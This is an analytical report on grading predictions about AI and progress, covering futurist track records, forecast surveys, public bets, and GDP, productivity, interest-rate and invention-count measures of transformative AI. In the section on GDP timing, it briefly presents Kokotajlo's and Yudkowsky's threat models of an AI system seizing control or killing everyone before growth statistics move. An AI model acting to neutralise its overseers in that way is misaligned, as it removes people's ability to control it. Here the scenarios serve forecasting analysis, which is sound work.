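How impressive those scores are depends on how difficult the predictions were. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions that something impossible, such as time travel, would not happen. Asimov's successes were more detailed and less obvious, but very few of them were near the top of the difficulty scale, and only one of his misses was. Scorers moved one of Clarke's predictions down to difficulty 3, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake. When only a few predictions count as hard, one such decision can noticeably change the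 hit rate on them.

Vague wording also made some predictions hard to grade. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be "in the works". The first part was right, but grading the second depends on whether a space agency's long-range plans count as "in the works".

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Arb's report (Leech 2022), concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The programmer Dan Luu graded a different group of futurists much more harshly. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and found the predictions of John Naisbitt, who wrote about social trends, too vague to score. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thinks the overall record is quite bad and that Karnofsky and Arb are wrong about it.

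Hit rates alone don't establish whether futurists predict better than ordinary people, because nobody knows what rate an ordinary person would have achieved. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but chance has no clear meaning when the predictions aren't yes-or-no questions with known odds. One of his readers proposed a better comparison, which involves showing a futurist's list to non-experts, recording which items they believe, and grading both the list and their answers after ten years. The non-experts would get no credit for thinking of the predictions, which is often the harder part.

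### Which predictions get graded

These studies cover only people who wrote down predictions that someone could grade, and usually people whose predictions others remembered. Luu's accuracy figures exclude Naisbitt because he was so vague. If that happens often, the graded predictions will be clearer than futurism in general, and they can't show how vague the average claim is. They also don't show whether precise forecasters predict the future better. Precise forecasts are easier to mark wrong, as Kurzweil's virtual reality predictions were.

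Samples of AI predictions have the same weakness. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the predictions in one well-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Patterns in that collection may reflect the habits of these groups more than those of AI researchers in general.

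Famous failed predictions may also be less clear than they look. Muehlhauser traces Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years back to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face, so he wasn't forecasting a world without human workers. A better-known prediction is weaker evidence because it may be a misquotation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained enough other errors that Muehlhauser doubts the quotation.

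Graders make mistakes too. Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala concluded in 2012 that experts' predictions about when AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to errors in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed.

### Forecasts about AI in 2025

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by settling the questions first. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, began asking people to forecast a set of AI measures for the end of 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared the median answers with what happened.

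| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
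| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well but did badly on outcomes outside the tests, underestimating revenue and overestimating public worry. Part of the revenue error came from the question, which gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, the combined revenue rate had already reached about $6.4 billion. Even from that higher base, the $16 billion forecast implied growth of 2.5 times in 2025, while actual growth was about 4.8 times.

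Some of the successful predictions were also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result came from testing one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. Epoch's figure for OSWorld rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch published the comparison.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings in four areas. One question became void when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list. The other three ratings all rose, after median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company are far too few to judge the forecasters. The 30% forecast was for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where many forecasters had doubted that AI could help non-experts much.

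People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. A year of accurate grading therefore did little to show which group's timeline was right.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that the scenario's numerical measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

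To get such a figure, a grader compares how far each measure actually moved with how far it moved in the scenario, then combines the results, so that 100% means on schedule and 50% means half speed. The result depends on how the grader defines movement. If a quantity grows tenfold in a year in the scenario but only fivefold in reality, it has gained 4 units instead of 9, which is 44% of the expected growth in absolute terms. In proportional terms, the figure is 70% (ln 5 / ln 10). For a test score, a grader might instead compare how long it took to reach today's level. If that took six months in the scenario and twelve in reality, the pace is 50%, however many points the score rose.

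The average also hides differences between the measures. Two measures at 65% average the same as one at 130% and one that hasn't moved, but the second case would be much worse for the scenario if the stalled measure drives the others. The average pace also doesn't translate directly into a date. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. But progress in the scenario speeds up as AI does more of the research, so an early lag could grow, or disappear if that feedback starts on time.

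It isn't clear that 65% counts as a miss. The researcher Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions each year under the name jessicata, puts the authors' median for such a programmer at roughly 2028 when the scenario came out. The scenario ran faster than their own central forecast, so the 65% counts against the scenario but agrees fairly well with what they believed.

### A conditional claim on the wrong clock

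Taylor's list of predictions for later years originally included Forethought's "century in a decade", dated 2035. A reader asked where the date came from, since that decade starts only once AI reaches parity with human researchers. Taylor said the wording had confused her. MacAskill and Moorhouse invite readers to imagine the discoveries of the century to 2125 "over the course of just ten years", and a few lines earlier they do the same for the decade after 1925. Both passages sound as if the ten years start immediately.

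If nobody had asked, someone checking the list in 2035 might have wrongly marked the prediction false. The prediction would be void if the condition had never come true, and would have eight years left to run if the condition had come true only in 2033.

Taylor replaced it with another claim from the same paper, that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold, probably well within a decade. This claim is much easier to grade, but it is about the computing power that goes into AI rather than the progress that results. A list of gradable predictions can easily fill up with claims like this, because the predictions people care about most tend to be conditional.

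People can disagree about how to grade even an unconditional prediction with a deadline. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marked this "false in the relevant sense". A reader objected that lines of code were the natural measure. Taylor replied that a short script can produce any number of worthless lines, and that a better measure would be AI's share of the code that large technology companies adopt. She thought this share was below 90% in September 2025, which is probably right, but Amodei hadn't said which code he meant.

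### Three attempts to bet

A bet should prevent such arguments, because both sides have to agree on the terms before they put up money. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The money, with interest, goes to a foundation of the winner's choice.

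Kapor and Kurzweil negotiated unusually detailed rules. Three judges each question the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the people.

The bet is still open in October 2026. Chatbots have done well in easier versions of the test. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted only five minutes, too short to count for the bet. The rules also require someone to stage the test. If no one enters a suitable machine by the deadline, Kapor wins, even if one could have passed.

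Kurzweil has already considered losing the bet narrowly. In a film he made, an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then get the money, but says his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", since Kapor's real view is that it will take centuries if it happens at all. That may be a fair comparison of their outlooks, but this time he had agreed to a deadline with an opponent, so he can't count a late pass as a win.

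In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet to people who thought transformative AI was close. Someone who expects the world to change completely has little reason to want a payout afterwards, so they chose events that should come before that change. They offered to bet that no more than one item on their list would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their own favour. The list included a score above 90% on MATH (a set of competition problems), a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge (based on the International Mathematical Olympiad), a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, and a robot that could load and unload dishes at nearly human speed.

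AI improved quickly at mathematics. OpenAI's o1 model passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad. Two events would be enough to beat the offer for 2026, but whether the second happened depends on whether the bettors meant the Olympiad itself or the Grand Challenge, which they named. The Grand Challenge has its own formal rules, including one that the AI must be open source, and these systems weren't. One reader who works with robots had predicted that neither event would happen by 2030, but declined to bet.

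Winning on two mathematics questions would not show that transformative AI is close, either. Barnett and Besiroglu used exam results as a proxy to make their disagreement testable, but someone could expect AI to do well on exams long before it changes the economy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known researchers on the risks of AI, ran into this problem. Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary progress until AI suddenly transforms the world, while Christiano expects growth to speed up smoothly, with large economic effects along the way. In 2021 Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, but after a long argument they found very little to bet on.

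One reason is that Christiano and Yudkowsky both forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. Their views differ most about what happens near the end, when it may be too late to collect on a bet. Christiano also likes to forecast revenue and investment, which Yudkowsky doesn't much care about. And Yudkowsky often expected a surprise but couldn't say what it would be, so he had no particular trend to bet against. Christiano complained that this let Yudkowsky claim any surprise as a success afterwards. Yudkowsky replied that if Christiano thought the future was so predictable, he should publish his own forecasts.

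Modest disagreements over probabilities also take many bets to settle. Christiano worked through a case in which he gives each of eight surprising events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none happens, the result favours Christiano by a factor of (0.96 / 0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6. In either case, someone who began undecided would favour one forecaster over the other by no more than about two to one.

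They did find one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 4%. If the July 2025 results count, they favour Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least four. But Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before AI had any massive economic impact, so losing on this question would be weak evidence against his view that the larger change will be smooth.

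## Economic output as the test

Many people who study the largest claims about AI share Paul Christiano's preference for betting on revenue and investment. Many of them also use a broader measure, the growth of the whole economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and the sum over all countries is gross world product. Statistical offices publish these figures on a schedule, so neither side of an argument decides who was right.

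### From a comparison to a growth rate

The growth test developed from a definition that did not specify a growth rate. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He admitted that this left much to judgement, so he added a longer definition with three ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit with such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. The third way was for a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself.

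Only the test about jobs and wages contains a number. The other two still require the grader to decide what counts as comparable to the industrial revolution. The jobs test also concerns what AI can do, whether or not employers use it, so AI could pass it while GDP stayed on trend. A later note from the same foundation, Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, stresses that the intended change is far larger than what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution", but that comparison does little to help a grader decide.

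In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky narrowed the idea to what he called PASTA, meaning AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. One reader objected that this definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. The reader argued that automation of research might rise slowly from 90% to 99% over many years while growth stayed ordinary, and that a scientist from the past might say computers had already taken over most of the work. The reader added that the comparison with the industrial revolution was no clearer. World output roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so existing software could arguably qualify. Karnofsky agreed that the term was too vague to give to professional forecasters. He kept it because he hadn't seen a better way to describe what worried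 him, and because he believed that full automation would make science dramatically faster.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already defined transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that everyone who could profit from it uses it (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2020, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*). The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration means growth of about 30%. Karnofsky uses the same figure as the threshold for "explosive growth", and thinks PASTA might bring 100% a year or more.

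The tenfold figure is based on how much growth sped up with industrialisation. Matching the growth rate of the industrial revolution itself would be a very low bar, since Britain's economy grew by only 1% or 2% a year during most of it. But nobody knows the earlier pace well. If the world economy grew by 0.3% a year before industry, the later rise to 3% was tenfold, and if it grew by 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold. A sceptic can answer that the well-established fact is an increase of about three percentage points, and that a second revolution of the same size would take growth to 6%. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" can therefore mean growth of 6% or 30%, depending on whether one adds three percentage points to today's rate or multiplies it by ten.

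### What each threshold lets through

| Growth of world output | Time to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | Roughly the recent pace |
| 12% | 6 years | Peak national growth in East Asia in the twentieth century |
| 15% | 5 years | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament |
| 19% | 4 years | Slower half of Christiano's test |
| 30% | 2.6 years | "Explosive growth"; Cotra's tenfold acceleration |
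| 100% | 1 year | Faster half of Christiano's test |

The 15% threshold comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about catastrophic risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the question as whether global real GDP in a year will ever exceed 115% of the highest GDP in any full prior year. Because the comparison is with the highest earlier year, regaining output lost in a recession doesn't count as growth. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 6% in 2021, so 2021 counts as growth of about 3%.

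World output has never come close to growing 15% in a year. In its best years since 1950 it grew between 6% and 7%. A 15% threshold would therefore produce few false alarms, but it would also have missed every technological upheaval so far. A participant in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* points out that American growth stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, the chemical industry and computers, so someone looking at a chart of it would struggle to find any of them. The economist Tyler Cowen makes the same point about the fifty years after 1870 in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022). He says people woke up in "an entirely different world", but he knows of no extreme growth figures from that period. He was answering an AI researcher, Mohammad Bavarian, who thought American growth could rise above 20% within ten years.

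Even extensive automation could fall short of the 15% test. In GATE, the simulation model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output grows by 12% a year when AI does 40% of all tasks. That is far faster than normal growth, but still below 15%. Growth in the model becomes explosive only around full automation.

Supporters of the high thresholds reply that 200 years of steady growth is a short sample. Over ten thousand years growth has mostly sped up, and according to Karnofsky, a model by David Roodman that extends that curve reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The same curve goes to infinity, at a median date of 2047, so growth can't follow it indefinitely. Karnofsky uses the model only to argue that explosive growth isn't absurd on its face. That limited use seems about right, since the steady growth of the past two centuries is the better-measured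 part of the record.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed a test of how abruptly AI would change things. The takeoff is "slow" if a four-year interval in which world output doubles finishes before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and "fast" if the one-year doubling finishes first. The name "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If neither doubling ever happens, the test has no result.

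Because the test compares an interval with one four times as long, anyone can run it on the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) did so with estimates of world output that go back to long before farming. The economy doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Every later speed-up, including the industrial revolution, was slow by this rule. The estimates behind the two early exceptions are sparse, though.

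*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a smooth rise in AI can still fail the test. Arithmetic in its comments shows where the threshold is. Suppose AI can do anything people can do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. With a little growth in human output, that is a doubling in four years, and the takeoff just counts as slow.

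If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is half of human output. In the four years before that, the total grows by only about 50%, or perhaps 70% if human output also grows at its ordinary rate, so the takeoff counts as fast. Both paths are smooth. Forecasters who seem to disagree about sudden breakthroughs may therefore disagree only about whether AI output will triple or quadruple each year. In one online exchange, Christiano gave a slow takeoff about a 70% chance, while Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it near 15% if output was the measure.

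### What forecasters expect

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, people with a strong record on shorter-run questions, gave a median chance of 2.75% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2100. The experts gave 19%. Neither figure is very stable. In a survey after the tournament, the experts' median fell to 10%, and Hadshar reports that the same group gave a 16% chance to "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as the same growth event. The chance by 2070 can't be higher than the chance by 2100, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters' answers were inconsistent in the same way, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

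People apparently took "transformative AI" to mean something other than a GDP figure, even with the figure printed beside the words. Superforecasters also gave a 13% chance that AI able to cheaply replace human labour, or something as profound, would arrive by 2070. That is more than three times the chance they gave to growth reaching the threshold, so most of them must have thought that such AI could arrive without 15% growth by then.

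*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the American economy, once with no conditions and once assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

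| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

When told to assume that machines outdo people at most things, the median economist expects the American economy to grow a little more slowly than it did from 1951 to 1973, when growth averaged about 4% a year. The same economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55% in that scenario, from about 62% now, so they foresee an unfamiliar society without unusually fast GDP growth.

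Their reasons are mostly historical. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and the population is ageing. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth at all. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts questioned whether the measure would still apply, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey. They wondered whether the United States would still exist and whether factories in space would count towards its GDP.

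The spread around the medians is wide. For 2045–2049 with rapid AI, the typical economist's 80% range for growth runs from 1% to 7%. The survey is a poor guide to growth above that range, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the answers, and the AI experts' 90th percentile was right at the cap. All the thresholds for transformative AI are above 10%.

Published models are even further apart. In Daron Acemoglu's, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Anton Korinek has modelled an economy after artificial general intelligence in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. The best-known investment-bank forecast, from Goldman Sachs in 2023, is that AI will raise world GDP by a total of 7% over ten years (Cunningham, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, 2025), or about 0.7% a year.

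When Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the survey's long-run forecasts, most of it came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. This is evidence against Tom Cunningham's argument that economists and technologists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Better measurements of AI will therefore not settle the argument about growth. A forecast of 15% growth combines a claim about AI's capabilities with a claim about their effect on the economy, so if the forecast fails, it won't be clear which claim was wrong.

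### Progress that output misses

Real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending, as the economist Philip Trammell explains. This average works poorly when goods change in kind. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, showed the size of the problem in a 1990s study of lighting. People buy candles, oil, gas and bulbs for light, so he measured the price of 1,000 lumen-hours of light (a lumen is a unit of brightness). In 1800, an average worker had to work about 5.4 hours to buy that much light. In 1992, it took 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, a fall by a factor of about 45,000.

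The money price fell from about 40 cents to about a tenth of a cent. A conventional index built from the prices of lamps and fuels would have shown the price of light rising three- to fivefold over the same period. Nordhaus concluded that such an index overstates the change in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or at least 3.6% a year. Real output is spending divided by a price index, so it understates the growth in light by the same factor.

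He then guessed at the effect on living standards by assuming that the statistics for other fast-changing goods had similar errors. American real wages rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992 by the usual statistics, 40-fold with his low estimate of the bias, and 190-fold with his high one. The lighting figures are solid, but extending them to other goods is speculative, as the wide gap between his two results shows.

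A new good causes a different problem, because there is no earlier quantity to measure its growth against. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infected abscess that a cheap course of antibiotics would now probably cure. Once penicillin is on the market, statisticians can record its sales and any later fall in its price, but the accounts don't measure the change from having no cure at any price to having one.

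Free goods barely appear at all. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans in 2016 and 2017 how much money they would need to give up various online services. The median user wanted about $48 to go without Facebook for a month, and about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. GDP includes the advertising that pays for these services, which comes to far less. (Nobody should add up such answers across services, since losing one is easier when you still have the others.)

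AI adds to these difficulties. Coyle and Poquiz, two economists at Cambridge, list quality change, changes in how firms work, and inputs that cross borders as the main gaps in measurement. If a hospital reads the same number of scans but catches more tumours, a statistic that counts scans will not rise. They recommend measuring tasks and outcomes instead.

The last problem is that slow sectors can hold down total growth even when output is measured correctly. Suppose AI makes half the economy's output grow by 50% a year while the other half grows by 1%. Total growth is at first 25.5%. But the fast half's products get so cheap that people soon spend most of their money on other things. Once the fast half's share of spending has dropped to 5%, the same 50% growth yields total growth of only 3.5%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Trammell argues that with self-replicating robots we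 could see an explosion in prosperity, by anyone's definition, without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

None of this shows that growth has already sped up unnoticed. The baseline figures have the same faults, and if statisticians have always missed about as much as they miss now, correcting both periods changes the growth rate in each much more than the acceleration between them. Mismeasurement can explain away a slowdown only if the errors have got worse. The economist Chad Syverson tested this explanation for the American slowdown after 2004, which had reduced annual output by nearly $3 trillion by 2015, and found that unmeasured digital goods could account for only a small part of it.

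### Output that rises without new technology

American GDP grew by at least 17% in each of 1941, 1942 and 1943, as war orders put idle workers and factories to use. All three years would have met a test for transformative technology that required 15% growth in the United States alone. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because it had started pumping offshore oil. Ireland's grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there on paper.

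A threshold for world output avoids most of these problems. When patents move from one country to another, the gain in one country's accounts is offset by the loss in the other's. Countries that catch up by adopting old technology, as China did at 10% a year, are only part of the total. However, a world threshold would take longer to reach. If AI first transformed the United States, which makes up a quarter of world output, American growth of 30% would raise world growth to only about 10% while everyone else grew at 3%.

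### Whether GDP would move in time

Kokotajlo objects to GDP more for its timing than its accuracy. He cares about when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he argues that this could well happen before growth picks up. AI speeds up growth only after companies have built products and customers have adopted them. An AI system seeking control would only need to neutralise its opponents, which might take much less time.

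Kokotajlo's precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and it was fairly clear that their institutions would spread. The industrial revolution is usually said to have started in 1760, and Kokotajlo thinks world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Yudkowsky holds a starker version of this view. He expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case nobody could use growth figures to confirm his forecast.

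Christiano disagrees about the order of events. He expects AI powerful enough for, say, 50% growth to arrive before AI powerful enough for 100%, probably years earlier, and he expects companies to deploy AI products far faster than they deployed older technologies. He also thinks output is a good indicator of other things, including military advantage. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gave a modern version of the conquest example. American output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven, and a cautious observer would concede that growth had entered a new phase only after the second doubling. Those doublings correspond to annual growth of 4.7% and 10.4%, so a GDP threshold meant to serve as a warning should be far below 15% growth.

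GDP can also be defended as a test because the result is hard to dispute afterwards. Kokotajlo would rather judge the speed of change by measures such as how much warning people get, how many groups hold powerful AI and how strange the world has become. He concedes that his list has no precise resolution criteria, but says it is better to struggle to sharpen a definition that captures what matters than to sharpen one that doesn't. He is probably right for someone deciding what to worry about, but using his list to settle a bet could lead to the kind of quarrel that Kurzweil had with his graders. GDP is better at confirming enormous change than at ruling it out. World growth of 30% would be strong evidence that something enormous had happened, while growth of 3% would leave most of Kokotajlo's scenarios open.

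### Total factor productivity

TFP removes the most obvious false alarms, because it leaves out growth that comes from more machines and more work:

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = g_Y - \alpha\, g_K - (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *α* is capital's share of income, often between 0.3 and 0.4. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added roughly 0.65 percentage points to American TFP growth. That growth is now about 1% a year. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expects it to reach 1.5% a year by 2050, or 2.5% if AI progresses rapidly, and the AI experts also expect 2.5% in the rapid case.

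TFP is calculated from output, so it includes any errors in measuring output. It is also a residual, so it includes errors in measuring capital and labour, as well as rises and falls in how hard firms run their machines.

AI that replaces workers is itself capital, so it can raise output without raising TFP. Suppose capital's share is 0.4, the number of workers stays fixed, and the stock of capital, now mostly computers doing what people used to do, doubles every year. Output grows by a factor of 2^0.4, or 32% a year. That passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but TFP growth is zero because the added capital accounts for all of the increase. If the computers also improve, the result depends on whether statisticians count the improvement as extra capital or as TFP growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress, which they calculate in TFP, could therefore fail the test because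 of how statisticians classify the improvement.

### Long-term interest rates

GDP and TFP arrive after the fact. The real interest rate, which is the rate left after subtracting expected inflation, depends on what investors think will happen, and anyone can look it up today. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that it should reveal whether markets expect transformative AI. (Halperin is also one of the authors of the 2026 survey.)

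People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people think so, lenders become scarce and the rate goes up. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so fear pushes the rate the same way as hope. The textbook formula is

$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

where *ρ* is impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%.

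In early 2023 the American government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect either kind of transformative AI within thirty years. They supported the theory with data from many countries showing that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates, though some earlier research had found little connection between growth and rates. By 2025 the thirty-year rate had risen to nearly 2.5%, but government deficits could explain the rise, and the rate was still lower than in the late 1990s, when the first American thirty-year inflation-linked bonds paid over 3.5%.

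In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct link by tracking US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their simple model, this means investors became less confident of rapid growth, less afraid of extinction, or both. That is a surprising reaction to better AI, and the sample of releases is small.

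One objection is that the market may be wrong and investors have little reason to correct it. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet on higher rates, but may wait years for the payoff, and the money will be of little use if everyone is rich or dead by then. The formula also represents the population as one person. Workers who think AI will take their wages may save more, which pushes rates down even if they expect the economy to boom.

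Long-term interest rates are also a poor measure of small probabilities. A bond that pays out in thirty years is worth its usual amount if growth stays normal, and at worst nothing if growth explodes or everyone dies. If investors see a 20% chance of either, the bond's price should fall by at most 20%. Spread over thirty years, that raises the rate by at most −ln(0.8) / 30, or 0.74 percentage points a year. Even a 50% chance adds at most 2.3 points. The rate of 31% appears only if investors are certain of explosive growth and expect it to start at once. Low rates in 2023 were good evidence that markets didn't regard transformative AI as a near-certainty, but they were little help in telling a 5% chance from a 20% one, because ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing moves long-term rates by as much as the difference between the two.

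## Counts of inventions, patents and discoveries as the test

Output statistics and bond yields reflect technology only through what people produce, buy or expect. Some researchers have tried to measure the advances themselves by listing inventions, comparing patents, asking scientists to rank discoveries or tracking how well one technology performs. One test of these methods is whether they could have shown in 2000 that the twentieth century brought more progress than the nineteenth. A method that can't compare two finished centuries is unlikely to show in 2036 whether Schulman's ten years brought a hundred years' worth of progress.

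### One list, two trends

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Jonathan Huebner (2005), a physicist at an American naval weapons centre, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published chronology of science and technology. He divided each year's number by world population and fitted a curve, which peaks in 1873. American patents per head peaked in 1916. He concluded that technology was nearing an economic limit and had come 85% of the way to it by 2004.

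He also notes that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew faster. His formula shows how much the faster population growth matters.

| Year | Events a year per billion people | World population (billions) | Events a year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 1950 | 13 | 2.6 | 33 |
| 1980 | 9 | 4.4 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6 | 6.1 | 36 |
| 2024 | 3 | 8 | 23 |

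Huebner points out that the 2024 rate would be no higher than the peak rate of the Dark Ages. Yet on the same curve, the world would still produce slightly more important developments in 2024 than it did in 1873. Adding up the curve gives about 1.8 times as many developments in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth.

The total count of inventions is closer to what people usually mean by progress, because a vaccine works as well for the billionth patient as for the first. Dividing the count by population instead measures how hard it has become for an average person to invent something.

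So Huebner's list could have passed the test in 2000, as long as the count was not divided by population. The twentieth century produced about 180 years' worth of progress at the nineteenth-century rate. But this counts every event equally, and the chronology includes 37 events involving space shuttle missions. Huebner argues that removing such repeats would make the decline steeper. Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) reports an objection from the futurist John Smart that much modern innovation goes unseen. If he is right, the list leaves out too many recent events.

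Agreement with other lists is only weak evidence that a count is accurate. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a 2012 study that found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and the one in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray's inventory stops at 1950, and historians who read the same books may overlook the same developments.

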